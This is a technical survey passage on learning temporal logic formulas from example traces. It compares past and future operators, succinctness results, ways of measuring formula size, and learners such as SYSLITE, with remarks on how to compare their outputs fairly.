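Restrictions on negation also have mirrored effects for past operators. Artale and colleagues consider formulas of the form F φ on infinite traces, where φ may contain only Y, O, ∧, ∨ and literals. If such a formula is true on a trace, it stays true when steps are added in front, so it cannot require p at step 0. For example, no formula of this form is consistent with a positive trace of {p} followed by {} forever and a negative trace that adds an extra {} in front, although p alone separates them. The missing operator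 is "weak yesterday", which mirrors weak next and is always true at step 0. Artale and colleagues prove that with it, these formulas can express exactly the properties that X and F can.

### One rule across several operator sets

Laroussinie and colleagues use the rule that an alarm never rings unless there has been a problem. Let q mean that the alarm rings and p that there is a problem. The rule then says that every q is preceded by a p or coincides with one, which is G(q → O p). A stricter rule requires the p to come at an earlier step. Both can also be written without past operators:

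| Temporal operators | p at or before every q | Tree / DAG size | p strictly before every q | Tree / DAG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G with O and Y | G(q → O p) | 5 / 5 | G(q → Y O p) | 6 / 6 |
| Weak until | ¬q W p | 4 / 4 | ¬q W (p ∧ ¬q) | 7 / 5 |
| Release | p R (q → p) | 5 / 4 | p R ¬q | 4 / 4 |
| U and G | (¬q U p) ∨ G ¬q | 8 / 6 | ¬(¬p U q) | 5 / 5 |

For the first rule, the formula with "once" has three fewer tree nodes than the one with "until" and "always", but only one fewer distinct subformula. If the learner also has F and implication, it can express the rule as F q → (¬q U p), which has seven tree nodes, so "once" saves only two. If the learner has weak until, "once" doesn't reduce the size, because ¬q W p is smaller than the past formula. With release, the past and future formulas have the same tree size, but the future one has a smaller DAG because its two occurrences of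 p share a node.

For the stricter rule, the past formula is larger than the release and until formulas. The weak until formula has the largest tree here, although it had the smallest for the first rule. Moving p by one step changes which operator gives the shortest formula.

In slides for a talk, Markey (2022), in *Temporal logic with forgettable past*, gives a similar comparison for papers that a journal accepts only after someone submits them:

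- ¬F(accepted ∧ Y H ¬submit), with eight nodes
- ¬(¬submit U accepted), with five nodes

The two formulas differ on a trace where "accepted" is true only at step 0, although the slides present them as equivalent at step 0. Y is false at step 0, so the first formula accepts this trace and the second rejects it. The formula G(accepted → Y O submit) matches the second formula on every trace and has six nodes.

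### How much shorter a formula can get

For some properties the saving is exponential. Laroussinie and colleagues prove this with a rule about n + 1 propositions: every step that agrees with step 0 on p₁ to pₙ must also agree with it on p₀. Past operators can refer back to step 0 from anywhere. The formula O H p is true exactly when p was true at step 0, because H p can hold at some step only if p held at the very start. The rule is then

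G( ⋀<sub>1≤i≤n</sub> (pᵢ ↔ O H pᵢ) → (p₀ ↔ O H p₀) )

With ↔ as an operator, this has 6n + 6 tree nodes. (Laroussinie and colleagues mark the first step with ¬Y true instead, which gives a longer formula that also grows linearly.)

Suppose a formula φ without past operators expresses the same rule. Since φ depends only on the current and later steps, G φ applies the rule from every step, as if the trace began there. G φ therefore holds exactly when any two steps that agree on p₁ to pₙ also agree on p₀. An automaton that checks this must record the value of p₀ seen with each of the 2ⁿ combinations of the other propositions. There are at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> possible records, and the automaton needs a state for each. A formula with m nodes can be turned into an automaton with at most exponentially many states in m, so m must grow exponentially with n.

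Putting G in front of the past formula doesn't have this effect, because O H p still refers to the true first step. Laroussinie and colleagues add that φ must have exponentially many distinct subformulas, so merging repeated subformulas into a DAG doesn't avoid the growth.

On finite traces there are exponential gaps in both directions. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, use the property that some later step has exactly the same state as step 0. A pure-past formula judged at the last step can express this with a size that grows linearly in the number of propositions. (The formula they print also accepts every trace whose first state is empty. Requiring Y true at the later step fixes this.)

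If ψ is a future formula for the property, F ψ is true when some state occurs twice. The proof then requires a type of automaton that needs doubly exponentially many states to recognise a repeated state. Artale and colleagues choose nondeterministic automata and claim that even these need that many, but about 2<sup>n+1</sup> are enough, because the automaton can guess which step's state will recur, store that state and wait for it.

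The theorem still holds, because their traces give the required bound for the opposite property, that no state occurs twice. Suppose the first half of a trace contains each combination of p₁ to pₙ once, with some value of p₀ for each. The second half can contain every combination again without repeating a state only if it gives p₀ the opposite value each time. The automaton must therefore be in a different state at the halfway point for each of the 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> ways to assign p₀. Negating F ψ adds one node, so ψ must be exponentially large.

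The reversal fact also gives the opposite result. A small future formula can express that some earlier step has the same state as the last one, but every pure-past formula for this property is exponentially large. Neither pure-future nor pure-past formulas are therefore smaller in general. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) reports a similar result for a logic that applies pure-past formulas to the finite prefixes of infinite traces.

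Exactly how much a formula must grow when translated between future and past operators is still an open question. According to the 2024 article by Artale and colleagues, the best known method can increase the size triply exponentially, while the proven lower bound is singly exponential. For formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F, *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, by Artale, Geatti and colleagues, gives a translation into past operators that takes singly exponential time.

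### Whole languages and finite samples

These theorems are about formulas that classify every possible trace correctly. A learned formula only has to classify the sample correctly, so a small future formula with a different meaning may be enough. For example, if the sample for the property "the first state recurs" contains one positive trace that starts with {p} and negative traces that all start with {}, the smallest future formula is p, no matter how many other propositions there are.

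A finite sample can force the exponential gap, but it has to be very large. For a given n, there are only finitely many future formulas below the size in the theorem, and each misclassifies some trace. A sample containing one such trace for each formula rules them all out but remains consistent with the small past formula. However, a future formula can always list the positive traces, and its size grows linearly with the number of truth values in the sample. A sample that forces an exponentially large formula must therefore contain exponentially many truth values. For a few hundred short traces, the theorems don't determine how large the gap is, or even whether past or future operators give the smaller formula.

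Worst-case results can also be a poor guide to typical automaton sizes. The worst-case bound on the size of the smallest deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula is exponentially lower if the traces are reversed. But Zhu and colleagues found that on their benchmarks, the automaton for the reversed traces was often about the same size as the one for the original traces, or larger.

### SYSLITE, a learner for past operators

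A program that watches a running system can evaluate past operators as it goes. To update O φ, for example, it needs only the current value of φ and the previous value of O φ. In *SYSLITE*, Arif, Larraz and colleagues (2020) wanted such monitors to detect attacks on mobile phones. They note that a past formula of size n can be monitored with 2n bits of memory, while an equivalent automaton may need exponentially many states. Raha and colleagues used a modified version of their learner, also called SYSLITE, for the comparison with Scarlet.

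SYSLITE builds formulas from propositions, true, false, ¬, ∧, ∨, Y, O, H and S. A positive trace must satisfy the formula at every step, and a negative trace must violate it at some step. In effect, every formula has a G in front that doesn't count towards its size. Because the grammar has no implication, the rule about the alarm becomes ¬q ∨ O p, which has five tree nodes.

This convention limits what SYSLITE can learn. If a negative trace is a prefix of a positive one, as {p} is of {p}{q}, no formula is consistent with both, because every step of the negative trace is also a step of the positive trace with the same past. SYSLITE also can't always express a formula's negation, since "violated at some step" doesn't have the required form. Arif and colleagues therefore could not use Neider and Gavran's decision trees, which need both a test and its negation.

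Arif and colleagues define a formula's size as the number of its subformulas, excluding the formula itself. If repeated subformulas count once, this is one less than DAG size, so both measures rank formulas the same way. They describe the size in their SAT-based baseline as the depth of the syntax tree, although Neider and Gavran's method counts DAG nodes. Depth would rank formulas differently. For example, (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) has more nodes than Y Y Y p (seven versus four) but fewer levels (three versus four).

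**Arithmetic on rows of bits.** SYSLITE hands the search to a solver for syntax-guided synthesis, which looks for a function that fits a given grammar and given conditions. Like the GPU learner, it represents a formula's truth values on a trace as a row of bits, but it puts step 0 on the right. The row is then a binary number, and a few arithmetic operations evaluate each past operator. With x as the row for φ and y as the row for ψ:

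| Formula | Row |
|---|---|
| Y φ | x shifted left by one place |
| O φ | x ∨ (−x) |
| H φ | x ∧ ¬(x + 1) |
| φ S ψ | y ∨ (x ∧ ¬((x ∨ y) + y)) |

On the five-step trace above, the row for q is 10100, or 20 in decimal. In five-bit arithmetic, −20 is 32 − 20 = 12, or 01100. The bitwise "or" of the two rows is 11100, so O q is true at steps 2, 3 and 4, as in the table. Addition works because a carry moves through consecutive ones, just as the truth of H or S lasts through consecutive steps.

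The reversal fact also applies here. If step 0 is on the left, the formula for O computes F and the formula for S computes U. For example, the GPU learner's row for q is 00101, or 5. In five bits, −5 is 11011, and the bitwise "or" of the two is 11111, the row for F q. For traces that fit into one machine word, a single negation could therefore replace the series of doubling shifts.

Like the GPU learner, the solver also discards observationally equivalent formulas, which is safe under tree size but not under DAG size.

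**Tests on known policies.** Arif and colleagues took eight past-time formulas from the literature, mostly security and privacy policies. For each they generated samples of 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,250 random ten-step traces, used 80% for learning and kept the rest for testing. The baseline was their own version of Neider and Gavran's SAT-based learner with past operators, and each run had an hour. The table shows four of the policies and the total, with the number of samples on which each program found a formula and the number on which that formula was equivalent to the target:

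| Policy | SYSLITE: found | SYSLITE: equivalent | SAT: found | SAT: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transaction | 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| Secure file | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Chinese Wall | 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Dynamic separation of duty | 2 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| All eight | 37 of 40 | 31 | 18 of 40 | 11 |

(The last total includes a policy for which the paper lists two equivalent formulas but only one formula found, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

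SYSLITE was 60 times faster on average. The bank policy has the same form as the alarm rule, since every large transaction needs an approval at the same step or earlier. For each sample, Arif and colleagues took up to five consistent formulas and selected the one that did best on the test traces, so it was not necessarily the smallest.

For the Chinese Wall policy, a smaller formula can displace the intended one. The policy forbids access to the records of two competing organisations, a and b, in either order. The formula ¬(O a ∧ O b) expresses this with six nodes, but ¬(a ∧ O b) has only five. The smaller formula forbids access to a at the same step as b or later, but allows access to a first and b afterwards. A negative trace rules out the smaller formula only if it satisfies that formula at every step, and only about 0.4% of random ten-step traces that violate the policy do. The largest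 sample provides about 500 negative traces for learning, of which two on average would rule out the smaller formula. The next largest provides 200, of which fewer than one on average would. This probably explains why SYSLITE found the right policy only with the largest sample.

**Attack signatures.** The second study used 100-step traces from real phone networks. Arif and colleagues reproduced 11 known attacks in a testbed and inserted them into normal traffic. SYSLITE was 28 times faster than the baseline on average, and its signatures classified all the test traces correctly. An automaton learner handled long traces and large samples better, but its signatures were much less accurate.

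Most of the signatures are short, but some use "since". One of them is

report → (¬setup S secured)

It allows a phone to send a measurement report only if security has been activated and no new connection has been set up since then. With the G in front, this has seven nodes. One way to write it with future operators is

(¬report W secured) ∧ G(setup → (¬report W secured))

which has 12 tree nodes and eight distinct subformulas. Here the past formula is smaller even for a learner with weak until, because the future version has to state the same condition twice, once for the start of the trace and once for every new connection.

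Arif and colleagues compared two learners that both had past operators, so their speedups don't measure the effect of adding those operators. *PHOENIX* (2021), a later system for monitoring phone networks, also learns past-time signatures from finite traces. It extends Neider and Gavran's SAT-based method and minimises the number of subformulas. It uses formulas rather than automata partly because people can read them.

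## How should formulas from different learners be compared?

The sizes of two learned formulas are comparable only if both learners were allowed the same operators and counted size the same way. Even then, size doesn't show which formula is right about new traces. The first step in a fair comparison is to check whether the two formulas mean the same thing. If they don't, the next step is to test both on traces that neither learner was given.

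Published comparisons rarely do this. Bathie and colleagues write that comparing formula sizes with the GPU learner "makes little sense" because it has fewer operators than their own tool, Bolt. They still report the average size ratios quoted earlier, 1.09 for the GPU learner and 1.02 for Bolt. They give no such warning when comparing Bolt with Scarlet, although Raha and colleagues left "until" out of Scarlet.

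Besides operators, differences in which tasks were solved complicate the comparison. Each tool's ratio is an average over the tasks it solved, and the GPU learner solved 689 more than Bolt. Both tools solved every fixed-formula and Ordered Sequence task, so their averages for these two families cover the same tasks. The GPU learner's ratios were 1.06 and 1.04, and Bolt's were 1.00 on both. The largest gap was on the Subword tasks, where the GPU learner's ratio was 1.29 and Bolt's was 1.01. The target formulas for those tasks use only F, X and ∧, which the GPU learner has, so the way it splits large samples is a likelier cause of the gap than its missing operators.

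### What "minimal" leaves out

A table in Neider and Roy's survey lists the fragment of LTL each learner covers and the learner's guarantees. Ten rows are marked "full LTL", and five of those are also marked "minimal". The only guarantee listed for the GPU learner is that its formulas are consistent.

The label "full LTL" means that a learner can express every LTL property, but it doesn't specify which operators count as one node. The alarm rule, p R q, has size 3 for Camacho and McIlraith and size 6 for Neider and Gavran, although the table gives both learners the same two labels. The label "minimal" also covers different ways of counting size. The survey defines size as the number of distinct subformulas, but Ielo and colleagues count every symbol, so a formula that is minimal for their learner may not be minimal by the survey's definition. Gaglione and colleagues learn from noisy data,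 so a "minimal" formula in their row may even misclassify some of the traces.

### A comparison on a common basis

A comparison should first check that both tools give each symbol the same meaning. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) defines p U q so that q must hold at a strictly later step, with p still true at that step. The trace {p}{p}{q} violates p U q under this definition but satisfies it under the usual one.

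The next step is to look for a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas. After each state of a trace, Roy and Huang work out what the rest of the trace must satisfy for each formula to hold. Take p U q and F q. After a state in which neither proposition holds, p U q can no longer become true, but F q still can. If q holds in the next state, F q is true, so the trace {}{q} satisfies F q but not p U q. The program searches through all pairs of remaining requirements, shortest traces first. If it runs out of pairs without finding a trace that satisfies only one formula, the formulas are equivalent, and only their sizes are left to compare. The number of pairs can be doubly exponential in the sizes of the formulas, but for small formulas the search usually ends early.

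To compare sizes, one rewrites both formulas with a single set of operators and reports tree size and DAG size. The sample about the alarm shows how this can reverse a ranking. A learner with release returned p R q, while learners without it returned p ∨ X q or p ∨ G q. The table gives their sizes before and after rewriting release with "until". The last two columns show errors on the other 61 traces that have three steps, of which 20 satisfy the rule and 41 violate it:

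| Formula | Size as returned | Size without release | Wrongly rejected (of 20) | Wrongly accepted (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p R q | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| p ∨ X q | 4 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| p ∨ G q | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

Tree size and DAG size are equal in every row. The correct formula is the smallest as returned but the largest after rewriting, so neither size indicates accuracy. False positives and false negatives also need separate columns, because a total error count can favor a useless formula. A formula that rejects every trace would be wrong on only 20 of the 61 traces, fewer than p ∨ X q.

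Rewriting a formula with different operators can overstate the size needed to express a property. A learner with release looks for the smallest formula when release is available, but the translation of that formula may not be the smallest one without release. The translated size is only an upper limit on that smallest size, and it can be far too high for "if and only if" under tree size, or for past operators. To compare search methods, it is better to give both programs the same operators before they start. Bathie and colleagues note that their enumeration works with any operators that are easy to evaluate, so they could run Bolt with only the GPU learner's seven operators.

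**How many test traces?** Roy and Huang prove a simple bound for tests on new traces. Suppose a formula classifies P random traces correctly. With confidence 1 − δ, its error rate on traces from the same source is at most

ln(1/δ) / P

For 100 traces and 95% confidence, the bound is 3%. It holds only if the formula was fixed before the test traces were drawn. Arif and colleagues used results on the test traces to choose among up to five formulas, so the bound doesn't apply to their test scores.

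A formula can also be wrong despite a low error rate. In the Chinese Wall example from the previous section, the smaller formula misclassifies only about 0.4% of random traces that violate the policy. A test with 100 such traces would miss the mistake about two times in three. A search for a distinguishing trace would reveal the mistake at once, if someone can say how to label that trace.

### Counting bits instead of nodes

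Node counts favour learners with many operators, because a larger set of operators costs nothing. Measuring the length of a formula's description in bits corrects this. If there are k labels to choose from (operators and propositions together), each node takes log₂ k bits, and a formula with n tree nodes takes about

n · log₂ k

The shape of the tree needs no extra bits, because the list of labels determines the whole tree if each operator comes before its arguments, as in "∨ p X q". The code is still somewhat wasteful, since many lists of labels are not formulas. With the GPU learner's seven operators and two propositions, there are 673,856 formulas of size 8. The code uses 25.4 bits for each, but 19.4 bits would be enough to number them all.

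The eight operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U and four propositions make 12 labels, so G p takes 7.2 bits. Without G there are 11 labels, and the equivalent formula ¬F¬p takes 13.8 bits. Including G saves 6.6 bits here, but it adds 0.13 bits per node to every formula, even those that don't use it, so F p rises from 6.9 to 7.2 bits.

Adding a single operator only slightly increases the number of bits needed per node. Going from 11 labels to 12 reduces the total number of bits if it removes one node from a formula of up to 28 nodes. Adding release, weak until, weak next and "if and only if" together raises the number of labels from 12 to 16 and the bits per node from 3.6 to 4. Removing one node then reduces the total only for formulas of up to nine nodes, which is about the largest size exhaustive learners can find.

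In the alarm sample, with two propositions, p ∨ X q takes 13.3 bits to describe without release, and p R q takes 10.4 bits with it. So the learner with release has the shorter description, even after accounting for the extra label.

The estimate n · log₂ k, for n nodes and k labels, applies to trees. A shared graph also needs bits to identify each operator's arguments, and the number of bits grows with the number of earlier nodes. With 12 labels, (p U G q) ∨ F(G q) takes 28.7 bits as a tree of eight nodes. Its graph has six nodes but takes about 31.2 bits once references to earlier nodes are included. Sharing saves bits when the repeated part is large or when few nodes separate it from its uses, as in p ∧ X p, which takes 14.3 bits as a tree and 12.8 as a graph. DAG size doesn't count the bits for references, so for many small formulas it measures description length less accurately than tree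 size does.

**Size as a prior.** Such a code also defines a prior, a probability for each formula before any traces are seen. A formula encoded in b bits has probability 2<sup>−b</sup>, so each extra node divides the probability by k. If the traces are labeled correctly, all consistent formulas fit the sample equally well, so the most probable is the one with the fewest tree nodes. Weighted operators correspond to a prior in which some node labels are more likely than others. Adding an operator lowers the probability of every formula that was already available.

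The most probable formula need not have the most probable meaning. With {}{} as the positive trace and {}{p} as the negative one, four formulas tied at size 3: G ¬p, ¬F p, X ¬p and ¬X p. The first two are equivalent, so among formulas of this size, "p never holds" has twice the probability of either of the other two meanings. A learner that picks one of the four at random would return that meaning twice as often as either of the others, but a learner that always picks the first on its list would return the same formula every time.

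### A language in which formulas can be much shorter

In *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020) learn formulas in PSL, an industrial standard that extends LTL by much more than one operator. PSL adds regular expressions, which describe patterns of consecutive states, and the operator ρ ↦ φ ("triggers"). The operator means that whenever an opening stretch of the trace matches the pattern ρ, φ must be true at the last step of that stretch. PSL can state that p holds at every second step, which no LTL formula can.

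Their theorem concerns two lassos, in which p holds for 2n or 2n + 1 steps, fails once and then holds forever. The formula

(p ∘ p)* ↦ X p

says that whenever p has held from the start for an even number of steps, it also holds at the next one. It has seven tree nodes whatever n is, and it separates the two traces. Every LTL formula that does so has size at least 2n, and X repeated 2n times in front of p has 2n + 1 nodes. A PSL formula can therefore be shorter by any factor. (As printed, the paper has the labels the wrong way round. The formula accepts the trace with 2n + 1 steps of p and rejects the one with 2n.)

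Counting bits instead of nodes reduces this advantage. With one proposition, the eight LTL operators above give nine labels, and adding ↦ and the three operators for patterns gives 13. At n = 3, both formulas have seven nodes, but the LTL formula takes 22.2 bits and the PSL formula takes 25.9. From n = 4 on, the PSL formula is shorter by both measures.

Such gains were uncommon in tests. Roy and colleagues compared their PSL learner with Neider and Gavran's LTL learner on 1,217 samples generated from common LTL properties and 390 generated from PSL formulas. The PSL learner found a smaller formula on 52 samples. On the LTL samples, it mostly returned ordinary LTL formulas of the same size, and it ran out of time on 38% of them, compared with 25% for the LTL learner. On the PSL samples, it used the new operators 68 times and recovered the exact target 40 times. The extra operators thus help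 when the property requires them, but otherwise they mainly lengthen the search.

### Can more traces make the convention irrelevant?

Each new trace can rule out rival formulas, so one might expect every learner to return the same property once the sample is large enough. For finite traces, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, determine which operator sets allow this. They ask whether every formula has a finite sample that singles it out, meaning that all other consistent formulas built from the same operators are equivalent to it. In the table, F⁺ stands for "at some later step, not counting this one". With at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator, a set has this property exactly when it is contained in one of these six:

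| Temporal operators | Boolean operators and constants |
|---|---|
| X, F⁺ | ∧, true |
| F | ∨, true, false |
| F | ¬, true, false |
| X, F, F⁺ | true |
| X | ¬ |
| F⁺ | ¬ |

Any operator set that includes "until", or both ∧ and ∨, allows formulas that no finite sample can single out. All seven learners in the earlier table have both ∧ and ∨, so this applies to each of them.

The first set works because one positive trace can limit how many steps ahead a formula can refer to. If all propositions are true at every step of that trace, any formula that requires something after the last step is false on it. That leaves finitely many formulas with different meanings, and each incorrect one can be ruled out with one trace. For example, with X and ∧, the positive trace {p}{p} and the negative traces {}{p} and {p}{} are enough to identify p ∧ X p. If the learner also has ∨, the formula (p ∧ X p)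 ∨ q fits the same three traces.

With F and ∧, the property already fails. Consider the target F(p ∧ q), which says that p and q are true together at some step. Its rivals have the form

F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ F(q ∧ …))))

Every trace that satisfies the target also satisfies the rivals, because a single step where both p and q hold meets all the requirements. On a trace without such a step, each requirement must be met at a different step. A rival with more requirements than the longest trace has steps is therefore false on all the negative traces, and such a rival exists however long the traces are.

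A learner that minimises size can still return F(p ∧ q), which has four nodes, while a competing formula with n requirements has 3n − 1 nodes. The traces only have to rule out the other formulas of equal or smaller size, because the learner already prefers F(p ∧ q) to any larger formula. So for these operator sets, a convention is needed however much data there is.

Enough data can, however, make the choice between two particular conventions irrelevant. As mentioned in the introduction, for each target, some finite sample is enough for a learner with a fixed list of formulas to find the target or an equivalent formula, and adding more correctly labelled traces doesn't change its answer. Two such learners, such as one that orders its list by tree size and one that uses DAG size, will therefore both return the target or an equivalent formula when given their combined samples, as long as both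 can express it. The necessary sample may be very large. A general bound that ten Cate and colleagues derive from automata is doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

Using infinite traces as examples helps in some cases. F(p ∧ q) is false on the lasso that alternates {p} and {q} forever, while all its rival formulas are true on it, so this one trace rules them all out. On infinite traces, every formula built from X, ∧, ∨ and constants also has a finite sample that singles it out. With F, ∧ and three propositions, some formulas still have no such sample.

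Patterns that each stand for many finite traces are more powerful than individual traces. For F(p ∧ q), two patterns are enough to rule out every other LTL formula over p and q. The positive pattern is any number of states, then a state with both p and q, then any number of states. The negative pattern is any number of states that each lack at least one of p and q. An engineer could write these two patterns more easily than label hundreds of traces.

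Two formulas that disagree only on traces that cannot occur are equivalent in practice. Roy and Huang also tested their learner in simulated environments, such as a taxi and a building with a locked door, where only certain traces are possible, and the learner treated such formulas as equivalent. It needed 2.5 further labels on average, compared with 6.2 for unrestricted traces, though the targets also differed.

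### When there are only positive traces

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) introduced the learner for positive traces mentioned earlier. The learner looks for a language-minimal formula within a size limit n, meaning that no stricter formula within the limit also accepts all the positive traces. Without the limit, it could return a formula that just lists the given traces.

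Because of this limit, the size measure can change the answer. Suppose the only positive trace is {p}{p}{p} and the limit is 4. G p is a possible answer under tree size but not under DAG size, where the stricter formula p ∧ X G p also fits the limit. That formula has four distinct subformulas but five tree nodes. It is stricter because it requires p at every step, as G p does, but also rejects the one-step trace {p}. Raising the limit can change the answer in the same way, even if the traces stay the same.

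The main algorithm starts with "true" and repeatedly asks a solver for a formula within the limit that accepts all the positive traces and is not implied by the current formula. If the new formula implies the current one, it takes its place. Otherwise the program finds a trace that only the new formula accepts and adds it as a negative example, which rules the new formula out. It stops when the solver finds nothing more. (The printed pseudocode adds a trace that only the current formula accepts, which would rule out the wrong one.)

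To be sure that one formula doesn't imply another, the solver may have to consider traces of up to 2<sup>2<sup>n+1</sup></sup> steps, where n is the limit on distinct subformulas. In their tests, Roy and colleagues set n to 10 and considered only eight steps, so the results may not be language-minimal. They generated 10,000 positive traces from each of 12 common patterns. The learned formula was equivalent to the pattern or stricter on five of the 12, compared with three for a version that relied on negative examples alone. From simulated drone flights, the program learned rules such as G(yaw → roll), which means every change in yaw comes with a change in roll. Roy and colleagues did not repeat the tests with other limits or with tree size, so it is unclear how many of the formulas depend on these choices.

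### Are shorter formulas easier to understand?

If people read the formulas, the best size measure would be the one that predicts how well readers understand them. Roy, Fisman and Neider call size a crucial metric for interpretability, but they did not test this on people. Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher, so their results don't show whether users can judge the traces.

The only direct evidence here is the study by Siu and colleagues described in the introduction, which found no significant effect of length or depth on accuracy. But its specifications differed in meaning as well as length.

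A better test would show people the same property in different forms and record their accuracy and speed. One pair could be p R q and ¬(¬p U ¬q), where the shorter formula uses a less familiar operator. Another could be p ∧ X(p ∧ X(p ∧ X p)) and (p ∧ X p) ∧ X X(p ∧ X p), where the first has the smaller tree and the second the smaller DAG. DAG size would be the better guide only if readers recognise the repeated p ∧ X p the second time instead of working through it again.
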